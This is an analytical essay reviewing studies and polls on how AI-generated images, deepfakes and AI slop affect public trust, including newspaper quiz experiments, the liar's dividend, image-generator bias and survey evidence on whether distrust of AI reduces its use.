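When Americans can't tell whether something online is real, they usually assume it isn't. GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* describes a YouGov survey in which people who were unsure were six times more likely to assume the content was fake than real. More than 60% came across such content at least several times a week.

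People's confidence that they can spot fakes can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, 71% had at least some confidence in their ability to recognise AI videos. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did real human faces, and those who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

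Someone who dismisses every picture as AI will never fall for a fake, but will be wrong about every real photograph. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, a game and repeated practice with feedback. Training improved people's recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real ones. However, tips about visible flaws will probably go out of date as image generators improve.

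### A German newspaper tests its readers

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, studied what happens to a trusted newspaper when its readers learn how hard it is to spot AI images. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. Half had to identify the AI-generated images in three pairs of pictures. The others had to say which countries a set of real photographs came from.

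Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the geography questions. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or none), so random guessing would have got 25% right. About 2% of readers got all three right.

The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in the news by 0.1. The drop in trust was small. About 54% of the people who took the geography quiz trusted the news more than the average person who took the AI quiz; with no effect, it would have been 50%. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale that went up to 3. Trust in Germany's public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild and social media platforms also fell. The survey asked about publishers and platforms, so it doesn't show whether readers came to trust AI less.

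Yet readers who took the AI quiz then used the newspaper more. Their daily visits were 2.5% higher over the next three days, and their retention rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher after five months. Because few subscribers cancel within five months, this difference cut cancellations by about a third. The retention analysis covered about 6,000 subscribers, so the effect amounts to roughly 35 people who would otherwise have cancelled. It is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain.

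### Why would people read a newspaper they trust less?

The researchers' explanation is that trustworthy news becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. In their model, people want accurate information, and every source has some error. AI fakes add to the error of every source, but a good newspaper can keep some of them out. If fakes add Δ to an ordinary source's error, they add only αΔ to the newspaper's, where α is between 0 and 1.

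Suppose a newspaper starts with an error of 2 and a social media feed with an error of 4 (the numbers are invented). Fakes then add 1 to the newspaper's error and 4 to the feed's. The newspaper's error is now 3, so its readers are right to trust it a little less. But the feed's error is now 8, so the gap between them has grown from 2 to 5, and a reader who has to get her news from somewhere has more reason than before to choose the newspaper.

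The model predicts this only for outlets that are good enough at keeping out fakes. An outlet that is bad at it (with an α close to 1) becomes less accurate without gaining much advantage over its rivals, and should lose readers. The experiment involved one highly trusted newspaper, so it can't test whether such outlets lose readers.

Another possible explanation is that readers were grateful to Süddeutsche Zeitung for warning them about fakes, which may have made it look helpful or expert. The geography quiz rules out that readers came back merely because they enjoyed a quiz, but not that the quiz about fakes made them see the newspaper as more useful. The extra visits also came from people who already read it heavily, not from light readers, whom a newspaper would most like to win over.

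Readers' answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. They reported slightly less trust and no change in how much they would pay for news, but they read more and cancelled less often. When the researchers surveyed 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no remaining effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

The same team has run a larger trial on deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio of real people doing or saying things they never did. According to the registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the team divided about 150,000 subscribers, up from a planned 100,000, into three groups. One received an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, another received an unrelated article, and the third received no email. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Comparing the first two groups would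 show whether the earlier effect also appears in a much larger sample.

### What if the newspaper uses AI images itself?

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, asked 2,870 UK adults to read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site whose writers are academics. The researchers randomly gave each person either the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label identifying it as AI-generated. Participants chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter, and then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

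| Image | Thought it was AI | Signed up | Signed up, among those who thought it was AI | Signed up, among those who thought it was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| Real photo, credited | 43% | 39% | 36% | 42% |
| AI image, no label | 46% | 37% | 31% | 42% |
| AI image, labelled | 52% | 37% | 33% | 41% |

The choice of image made almost no difference to sign-ups. The sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about eight percentage points, though not a small one.

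Although 47% said an uncredited real photograph was AI, fewer may have been suspicious of it while reading. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", and people who had no idea and guessed would have split about evenly. Even with a label under the AI image, only 52% said afterwards that it was AI, so many people probably hadn't noticed the label or had forgotten it.

People who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, whether or not they were right. The researchers conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they randomised only which image people saw, not what people believed about it. Someone who already distrusts the news is probably more likely to suspect a picture of being fake and less likely to want a newsletter, which alone could produce the gap. The question about the image also came after the sign-up decision, so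 people who had just turned down the newsletter might have been readier to find fault with the article.

For the same reason, one of the paper's more surprising claims is misleading. The paper reports that AI images *raised* sign-ups by about ten points among people who misidentified the image. But people who misidentified the AI image thought it was real, while people who misidentified the photograph thought it was AI. The comparison therefore only measures, again, the gap between people who thought the image was real and people who thought it was AI. In the table, people who thought the image was real signed up at almost the same rate in all four groups.

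The researchers tried to avoid the problem by using the labels, which they had assigned at random and which changed some people's beliefs. The resulting estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. The method did suggest that believing an image is AI-generated lowers people's opinion of the outlet, but the labels changed few people's beliefs, which makes such estimates unreliable. The method also assumes that a label affects opinion only by changing what people believe about the image, but one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

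In a simpler and more convincing comparison, people who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality about 0.15 standard deviations lower than people who saw the credited photograph. So a news site that openly uses an AI image probably loses a little trust, but there is no good evidence yet that it loses readers.

### Does an AI portrait make its owner look dishonest?

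In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to randomising belief by randomising what people were told. In December 2023, they showed each of 817 US adults three professional-looking portraits. Some were real photographs, and others came from an app that generates new portraits from a person's existing pictures. The researchers captioned each portrait as AI-generated or credited it to a photography agency, regardless of its true source.

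Participants rated the AI portraits as slightly better pictures than the real photographs, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. An AI caption lowered the rating by 0.15 points but did not significantly change how trustworthy the person in the portrait seemed. The estimated fall in trustworthiness was 0.05 points on a nine-point scale, and the data make a fall of more than about 0.3 points unlikely.

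This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lose trust in someone who admits to using AI. The results may differ because a professor who has AI grade essays is handing over part of the job, whereas few people expect anyone to take their own portrait. The researchers also supplied the captions, so nobody in the pictures seemed to be admitting or hiding anything. People might well judge a date more harshly for looking nothing like their AI-generated profile picture.

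Reactions also varied with how much people said they knew about AI. Those who said they knew little thought worse of both the picture and the person when the caption mentioned AI, while those who said they knew a lot reacted more favourably. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and measured knowledge with a single question, so this is only tentative evidence that familiarity reduces the penalty.

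The evidence on art is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed AI had made them. Long and colleagues cite another in which naming an AI as the artist made no difference. Both studies are about how people judge pictures, and someone can find an AI painting meaningless without distrusting anyone.

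### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also help people dismiss authentic evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, in work on deepfakes, called this advantage the "liar's dividend". The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* gives the example of Tesla's lawyers, who argued that a court should not rely on recordings of Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars because the recordings might be deepfakes.

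*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on whether such denials work, conducted with over 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

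Both versions of the claim worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Even members of the opposing party became less hostile. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was a statement blaming opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections.

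These results give only limited support to the worry about AI. The denials worked best against text, where people have always been able to lie without deepfakes. They also worked better than silence or an apology, but not clearly better than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. If "that's false" works about as well as "that's fake news", the politician benefits mostly from the denial itself, and would have before AI.

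Video may have become easier to deny since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany real videos of two US politicians slurring their words, and an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was fake.

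That is a large difference, but an apology is a weak comparison, because a politician who apologises for being drunk confirms the allegation. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the difference in ratings to the belief that the video was fake. Most participants were students, and few would have known the politicians. Voters who have watched a politician for years may be harder to fool.

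Neither set of experiments found that false claims of fakery reduced trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues did find that people who thought the video was fake trusted the media less. But the false deepfake claim, which they assigned at random, made people more suspicious of the video without lowering their trust in the media. This suggests that people who distrust the media are quicker to suspect fakes, rather than that suspicion causes distrust. The same tendency would also explain much of the newsletter gap in Britain. The sample was too small to rule out that suspicion lowers trust modestly.

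People can benefit from falsely calling real evidence AI-generated even if nobody believes them. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence at the International Criminal Court, notes that a commander who says a recording of an unlawful order is a voice clone can gain from the claim even if the judges reject it, because the prosecution may have to spend months proving that the recording is authentic. Such claims can have less effect on the public than on a court, which has rules to follow. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a tweet that dismissed an authentic recording from Sudan as AI-generated. Most of the people whose reactions the researchers analysed didn't believe the tweet, partly because they thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local slang, an argument that gets weaker as AI improves.

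Telling people that something is fake does not fully undo the damage either. *Beyond Credibility*, by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, describes an experiment with 802 people in which a deepfake harmed participants' opinion of a politician even though they did not find it very credible. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a similar result from more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, although most of the harm was brief.

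### Fake images in election campaigns

In October 2025, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, welcomes the political effects of a government shutdown. Schumer had said the words to a news site, but not on camera. The video carried a small AI label. An advertisement like this complicates the usual debate about deepfakes because it presents an accurate quotation in invented footage.

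It is hard to say how AI-generated images affected trust during the 2026 midterm campaign, because trust was already low. AP-NORC found in September that 53% of US adults thought the Republican Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 47% said the same of the Democratic Party's. These questions weren't about AI. The share of adults who found it easy to get factual information, 49%, had changed little since 2024, which is some evidence that AI images didn't cause a sudden collapse in trust.

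Fakes may do best among people who are already distrustful. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes fake AI videos of Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, announcing charges for using toilets, a tax on Christmas decorations and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. Many followed nearly the same template and targeted people who were likely to distrust the government. The researchers could not assess whether the videos changed anyone's attitudes. If the audience already distrusted Starmer, a survey that found low trust among viewers would be weak evidence that the videos caused it.

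### AI slop

Many complaints about AI images have nothing to do with deception. Pictures of Jesus merging with a shrimp were a popular genre on Facebook in 2024, and nobody is likely to mistake one for a news photograph. People call such pictures AI slop, a disparaging name for low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk.

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed posts and comments about slop from six Reddit forums. Users complained about flaws in the content and about platforms that push it into their feeds. They also worried about slop's effect on creativity and moral standards. Others found it funny, and some defended AI content they considered good by insisting that it was not slop. Li and Banks conclude that what counts as slop is partly disputed by its audience. Like the Drexel University study of Reddit, this one is evidence of what people complain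 about but not of how many do.

Much of this anger is aimed at platforms. A user who sees twenty AI-generated cat pictures in a row can blame the person who posted them, the software that made them or the company that chose to show them to her, but only the company could easily keep them out of her feed. Slop could therefore reduce trust in Facebook more than in image generators.

This mistrust also harms people who don't use AI. Low (2026) reposts an article in which Padgham, who makes videos for brands, says that over six months more commenters asked whether his work was AI slop. He had to reassure many Instagram users that it wasn't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research suggesting that AI-written content loses trust mainly when people believe that some of the content is AI and some isn't. If the same holds for pictures, honest artists lose viewers' trust because viewers can't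 tell their pictures from AI-generated ones. This resembles the used-car market, where buyers who can't identify the bad cars offer less for all of them.

### Stereotypes that anyone can see

Bias is easier to see in an image generator than in a loan model, where most applicants can't detect it. Someone who asks for ten pictures of a chief executive and gets ten white men can notice the bias without statistics.

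*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) made such patterns even easier to see. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce many portraits for each of 40 short descriptions, such as "a doctor" or "a felon". Software then lined up the faces and blended each set into one typical face. The software classified only six of the 40 blended faces as female, including those for a nurse, a pharmacist, a receptionist and a social worker. Faces for criminals and marginalised people, such as refugees, had darker skin than those for white-collar workers. A description's social group accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone.

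Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023, but newer systems have related problems. Ding and colleagues cite a study that found that two more recent commercial generators, from Google and OpenAI, strongly tended to depict white people by default. They also cite a comparison with US labour statistics, which found that an earlier generator exaggerated the real differences between occupations rather than just reproducing them.

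Attempts to correct the bias can be just as visible. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War, and within days Google stopped it from generating images of people. People also disagree about which pictures are biased. After the Gemini incident, critics who had shown little interest in stereotyped pictures of nurses accused AI of bias against white people.

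### Imitations of living artists

Images also make it easier to understand the complaint that AI companies take people's work without permission. People can rarely tell which books a chatbot learned from, but they can see when a picture looks like a particular artist's work. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, had appeared in about 93,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion. Rutkowski had not agreed to this, and worried that searches for his name would soon turn up more imitations than his own paintings.

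An AI-generated image that imitates an artist's style is more persuasive as evidence to the public than in court, because copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. The imitation suggests that the artist's pictures, or other people's imitations of them, were in the training data, but it can't show whether the artist lost money.

Seeing AI imitate artists doesn't necessarily put people off using it. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, users flooded social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. In protest, many people quoted Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who had years earlier called an AI animation "an insult to life itself". But OpenAI said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in about a week. Not all of the images imitated Ghibli, but the most public complaint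 about imitation so far coincided with a surge in use.

### Do images lower trust in AI itself?

There is very little evidence that AI-generated images reduce trust in AI. The German and British newspaper experiments measured trust in publishers. Long and colleagues measured opinions of portraits and the people in them, and the experiments on the liar's dividend measured support for politicians and trust in the media. None of these studies measured whether participants trusted AI less afterwards.

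Ding and colleagues questioned 291 people, chosen to resemble the US population, about AI before and after showing them the bias in Stable Diffusion XL. Trust in AI's outputs fell moderately, by about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes, and so did belief that AI treats groups equally.

However, half of the participants saw the blended portraits and the rest saw a table of the same results, and trust fell in both groups. Learning about the bias apparently lowered trust, whether or not people saw any pictures. The portraits only got the message across faster. The study also had no control group that saw nothing about bias, so some of the fall may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted when they answered the same questions a second time. Participants saw evidence that researchers had assembled from a large number of images, whereas most users see only their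 own images.

Convincing images could even raise trust in AI's abilities. A Süddeutsche Zeitung reader who failed to spot any of the fakes has learned that AI is very good at making pictures. She may now have more confidence in what AI can do but less in how people will use it, and a survey with only a general question about trust in AI would show neither change if the two cancelled out. Harmful images, such as the sexualised pictures of real women that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced on request, give people a reason to distrust the company whose AI made them, even if nobody believes the pictures are real.

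## Do people who distrust AI use it less?

People who distrust AI use it much less than people who trust it, but part of this difference would probably exist even if distrust put nobody off. In November 2025, NORC asked US adults how often they used AI in their personal lives and how much they trusted the information it provides. The table counts people as trusting if they had "some" or "a lot" of trust:

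| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Share of this group who trust AI's information | Trusting people per 1,000 adults | Other people per 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 168 | 42 |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 117 | 43 |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 146 | 114 |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 76 | 304 |

The last two columns show the size of each group multiplied by its level of trust. They add up to slightly more than 1,000 because of rounding. Of the 507 people who trust AI, 76 (15%) never use it, compared with 304 (60%) of the 503 who don't trust it.

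People who don't trust AI are 45 percentage points more likely never to use it than people who do. The share who never use it also rises with the degree of distrust. About 45% of people with "not much" trust never use AI, so a slight majority of them use it despite their distrust. Among people with no trust at all, about 80% never use it.

If distrust caused the whole gap in AI use between trusting and distrustful people, non-use would fall from 38% of US adults to 15% if everyone came to trust AI. Distrust would therefore be keeping about 23% of US adults from using it. The true figure is probably lower, because other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

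### Why the real effect is probably smaller

Some of the gap may exist because good experiences with AI lead its users to trust it. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) found a similar pattern among British workers. Of those who had not used generative AI in the past year, 56% saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. The institute calls the relationship "potentially circular".

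Trust and use may also share a cause. A graduate with an office job has more uses for a chatbot than a bus driver does, and more chances to see it work well. In NORC's data, 78% of people with a degree use AI in their personal lives and 61% trust its information. Among people with a high school education or less, 50% use it and 41% trust its information.

But education can't explain much of the gap. If trust and use were unrelated among people with the same education, the differences between education groups would produce a gap in non-use of only about four points (assuming 38% of adults have a high school education or less and 35% have a degree). Age explains even less. People over 60 are much less likely to use AI than people under 30 (50% against 73%), but they trust its information almost as much (50% against 55%). Most of the 45-point gap must therefore come from distrust itself, from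 reverse causation or from causes that are harder to measure, such as interest in technology.

The effect of distrust could be larger than the 23%, because some influences make it look smaller than it is. For example, a distrustful accountant may use AI at home only because her employer made her learn it.

### Does using AI build trust?

If using AI builds trust, people should trust it more after using it for a while. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) tested this at North Carolina's transport department. There, 175 employees received training and had access for eight weeks to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Four in five had little or no previous experience with Copilot.

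The researchers compared the answers of 124 employees before and after the pilot. Average trust in Copilot was 3.20 out of 5 before and 3.24 after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Employees also found it less useful than they had expected (3.62 against 3.85), but they were just as keen to keep using it.

Individual opinions moved more than the averages. Of the 35 employees who began as sceptics, 40% became more favourable, while 68% of the 19 enthusiasts became less favourable. Some of this is regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give unusually high or low scores to give more ordinary ones later, even if nothing has happened in between. The pilot had no comparison group without Copilot, so it can't show how much of the change came from using it.

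Eight weeks of use evidently doesn't guarantee more trust, but experience could still produce NORC's pattern. Outside a pilot, people who find AI disappointing can stop using it, while satisfied people carry on. Regular users would then be more trusting than everyone else even if average trust never rose. The disappointed people might stop because they distrust AI or because it doesn't help them.

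### Worry and use in Britain

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examines whether worry about AI's effect on society helps explain why men use it more than women do. It draws on two rounds of a UK government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in total. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI in their personal lives at least once a week. The gap was much wider among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health, though the paper reports it as 17 percentage points in the main text and 19 in the appendix.

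According to the appendix, 14% of women with this worry used AI weekly, which is close to the figure for all women, so the worry doesn't seem to put women off. Among men with the same worry it was 33%, far above the figure for all men, and this is the main reason the gap is wide. Both women and men who saw AI as a risk to the climate also used it more than average. Perhaps people who use AI or read about it a lot are more aware of its possible harms.

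The figures for other worries fit the paper's argument better. Only about 12% of women who saw AI as a threat to privacy or to jobs used it weekly.

Stephany and Duszynski also trained statistical models to predict who used AI every week. A combined measure of worry was the second most useful predictor for women aged 18 to 35 and the fifth most useful for men of that age. These rankings show only how much each measure helped the models predict use, not whether worried people use AI more or less.

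The surveys questioned different people each year, so the researchers matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same gender and a similar age, education and occupation. They measured uptake as the share of matches in which the 2024 respondent used AI more than the 2023 respondent. Among women aged 18 to 35, uptake was 34% when the 2024 respondent was more optimistic than her match about AI's effect on society, and 14% when she was not. Among young men, the figures were 38% and 22%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

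Stephany and Duszynski conclude that optimism is more closely linked to use among young women. The increases of 20 and 16 points are so similar that they are weak evidence of a difference between the sexes. The increase among women is large, but the researchers state that their method does not identify causal effects. Two women of the same age with similar jobs may differ in curiosity or in whether their friends use AI, and one may have become optimistic because she started using it.

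### Trust and use in different countries

People in one country can be more hopeful about AI than people in another and still use it less. In *Embracing gen AI*, Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues (2026) compared Italy with the United States using 2024 surveys that asked the same questions. After accounting for age, education and similar traits, they found that Italians were 17 percentage points more likely to expect generative AI to improve their well-being. Italians also trusted their government to look after personal data in AI services more than Americans trusted theirs. Yet 31.0% of Italians had used generative AI in the previous year, compared with 36.4% of Americans.

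The researchers calculated that this 5.4-point gap would be 10.1 points if Americans used AI exactly as often as Italians of the same age, gender, education and work status. The United States had about twice Italy's share of graduates (33% against 16%), more people under 40 and fewer retired people, and these differences more than explained its lead. If anything, Italians were more likely to have used AI than comparable Americans. Among people under 40, 63% of Italians and 47% of Americans had used it.

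That is consistent with optimism encouraging use. But the Italian survey took place about six months after the American one, and AI was spreading quickly at the time. The mix of people, rather than optimism, explained the whole gap in weekly use. The comparison is better evidence that age and education can outweigh trust than that trust makes no difference.

Across countries, trust in AI and use of it tend to go together. The University of Melbourne's study of 47 countries found that both are higher in emerging economies. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, attributes both to the greater benefits AI offers people in those countries. If she is right, these benefits increase both trust and use, and making people in richer countries more trusting might do little to increase use.

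The full report, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), also shows that the belief that AI regulation is adequate is much more strongly correlated with trust in AI than with use of it. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.67 for trust and 0.45 for use. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the belief has in common with each, which is about 45% for trust and 20% for use.

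The report takes these correlations as a sign that better regulation would support adoption. But 83% of respondents did not know of any AI law or policy in their own country. Their views on whether the rules are adequate may therefore reflect a general feeling about AI or their government, which could also affect their trust in AI and their use of it.

### What non-users say

Polls seem to disagree about whether distrust is the main reason people don't use AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll of 3,727 UK adults, the most common barrier was a lack of trust in AI's content (38%), followed by privacy (32%) and ethics (28%). Only 15% mentioned cost.

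Ipsos, which conducted the poll, describes these in *What the UK thinks about AI* as barriers to "using or considering" generative AI, but they don't always stop people from using it. Many people who used AI every week also named a lack of trust, and young people named it more often than older people, although young people use AI more. Among people over 55, the main barrier was low interest.

Pollsters who question only non-users find that lack of need or interest is the most common reason for not using AI. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports this for the European Union, and INE, Spain's national statistics office, reports it for Spain. In the United States, Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* found the same, as did Pew Research Center (2026) more recently.

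| Non-users in | What they could choose | No need or interest | Distrust of AI or its accuracy | Privacy or security | Don't know how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2025 | One main reason | 64% | Not listed | 7% | 14% |
| Spain | Several reasons | 67% | Not listed | 44% | 43% |
| United States, summer 2025 | Several reasons | 54% | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| United States, February 2026 | "Major", "minor" or "not a reason" for each (the table shows "major") | 60% | 45% | 54% | 29% |

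The figure for privacy concerns is six times as high in Spain as in the European Union as a whole, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Many people worry about privacy, but few consider it their main reason for not using AI. The European figures also have no category for distrust of AI's answers, so a German who thinks chatbots are unreliable may have answered that he has no need for them.

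People who answer "no need" may therefore distrust AI, because they have little use for a source they expect to be wrong. Conversely, somebody who has never given AI much thought may tick "I don't trust it" because it is on the list and sounds like a good reason.

In the Pew survey, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots, and 45% of them called inaccuracy a major reason. That is about 23% of all adults, the same as the estimate from NORC's data. Many of the 23% probably had other major reasons too, and would not start using chatbots just because the answers became more reliable. Eurostat used a stricter question, about people's main reason for not using AI, and only about 5% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 named privacy and security.

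Pollsters could learn more by asking non-users what would change their minds. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, found that 51% of non-users in the United States and Britain said they would not use chatbots even with a strong security guarantee. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and a security guarantee would not make chatbots' answers more accurate. Still, removing one cause of distrust would apparently not persuade at least half of non-users to start.

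### Managers and job types

At work, people often use AI because of their job or employer. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. In that time, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from about 10% to 27%. In early 2026, the share was about 60% in technology and 15% in hospitality, travel and food. A waiter who trusts AI still has few chances to use it while serving customers.

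Employees who thought their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than other employees of similar age, education and background. This was the best predictor of frequent use among the workplace conditions that Makridis examined. Trust in the organisation's leaders was a much weaker predictor, as an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase of only 1.6 percentage points in frequent use.

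The survey measured employees' trust in their leaders, not in AI, so it doesn't show that companies can focus on plans and ignore trust in AI. Reverse causation could also explain part of the 27 points. Employees who use AI every day are more likely to have noticed their company's plan for it, and a company is more likely to write a plan if many of its staff already use AI. Makridis calls this part of the analysis descriptive.

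Employees who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Fear of losing a job to technology is a form of distrust, so this pattern is the opposite of the one in NORC's data. The most likely reason is that the jobs at risk from AI are the ones it can help with. A translator, for example, has more use for AI than a plumber does, and more reason to fear it. Fear might still lead some translators to use AI less, but a comparison of translators with plumbers would not show this.

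### Use has risen while trust has fallen

Distrust may not strongly discourage people from using AI. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both late 2022 and late 2024, adoption rose even though trust in AI fell and worry increased. The share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%, according to KPMG. In Brazil it fell from 71% to 44%.

The United States shows a similar contrast. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. In the latest survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one.

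These trends show that distrust has been too weak to stop use from growing quickly, but they don't show that it has no effect. Chatbots have also become more capable and easier to find, which gives even distrustful people more reason to use them. Suppose that these improvements alone would have raised US use from 33% to 59%, and that distrust reduced the increase by ten points (the 59% and the ten points are invented). Pollsters would still have recorded a rise to 49%.

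According to Makridis, frequent use of AI at work has risen since 2024 mainly because employees who already used it occasionally started using it more. Distrust that stops people from ever trying AI would not slow this kind of growth.

The same trends are a problem for the idea that use builds trust. Between April and November 2025, the share of US adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% in NORC's surveys, and daily and weekly use rose. If people who started using AI more often had immediately reached the level of trust that NORC's table shows for their new group, overall trust in AI's information would have risen by about eight points. NORC did not measure trust in April, but Quinnipiac University asked about it in April 2025 and March 2026 and found no increase, although many more people were using AI by the second survey.

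One possible explanation is that bad news about AI cancelled out the effect of good experiences. Another is that use builds little trust, and trusting people started using AI first. Each new group of users would then be more distrustful than the last, and overall trust could stay the same while use spread.

### Which tasks do people hand over?

Distrust may mainly limit what people use AI for, and counting users could miss that effect. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work, but only 13% of adults used them to get news and 10% for emotional support. Far more than 13% of people follow the news, so lack of interest in news can't explain the low figure, although many people may be happy with the sources they have.

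Loschiavo and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use AI for various purposes in the next year, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans averaged 2.9 for education and 2.1 for financial advice, and Italians averaged 2.5 and 1.5. People in both countries trusted AI less when the alternative was a banker than when it was a teacher. So people plan to use AI less for the task on which they trust it less, though part of the reason may be that fewer people want financial advice in a given year.

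At the North Carolina transport department, Copilot remained popular for communication and for summarising text. Fewer employees used it for charts, data and presentations than had expected to. This may have had more to do with how well it did these tasks than with trust. The department also told staff not to enter confidential information into Copilot, and not to rely on it for engineering or legal decisions without checking its work. An employee who doesn't use AI for a risky task may therefore be following the employer's rules rather than acting on their own distrust.

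Distrust can also reduce the benefit of AI without reducing the number of users. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes with AI. An employee who trusts the result saves 50 minutes, while one who spends 40 minutes checking it saves only ten. A survey would count both as users. The checking may still be worthwhile, since an error in the report could do more harm than the lost time. F-Secure found that 35.5% of chatbot users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident, and some of them would probably be better off trusting AI less.

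### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies randomly changed how much people trusted AI and then recorded whether they used it. The German newspaper experiment did something similar for news. Its quiz slightly lowered readers' trust but increased their visits, so lower trust doesn't always lead to less use.

An experiment on AI could start by giving several thousand people, including some who have never used a chatbot, free access to the same one. Half, chosen at random, would receive the results of an independent test showing that the chatbot was more accurate than most people think. The other half would receive equally long information about the chatbot that had nothing to do with its reliability, so that both groups got the same reminder that it existed. The researchers would measure everyone's trust a week later, then use the chatbot's records to see who used it over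 the next six months and for which tasks.

Suppose the test results raised the share of people who trusted the chatbot by ten points and the share who used it by two. Then about one in five of the people who came to trust it would have started using it as a result. That 20-point effect would be less than half the 45-point gap in NORC's data. The calculation assumes that the information affected use only by changing trust. This might not be true, because learning that a chatbot is accurate also makes it seem more useful. A legally binding promise not to keep users' conversations would be a better test, since it could increase trust without improving the answers.

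A second experiment could measure how using AI affects trust in it. Researchers would pay a random selection of non-users to use a chatbot several times a week for a few months, then compare their trust with that of non-users who were not offered payment. In NORC's survey, 68% of all users trusted AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. If trust rose close to 68% in the paid group and stayed near 20% in the other, use would explain most of that difference.

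## Do customers and colleagues penalise the use of AI?

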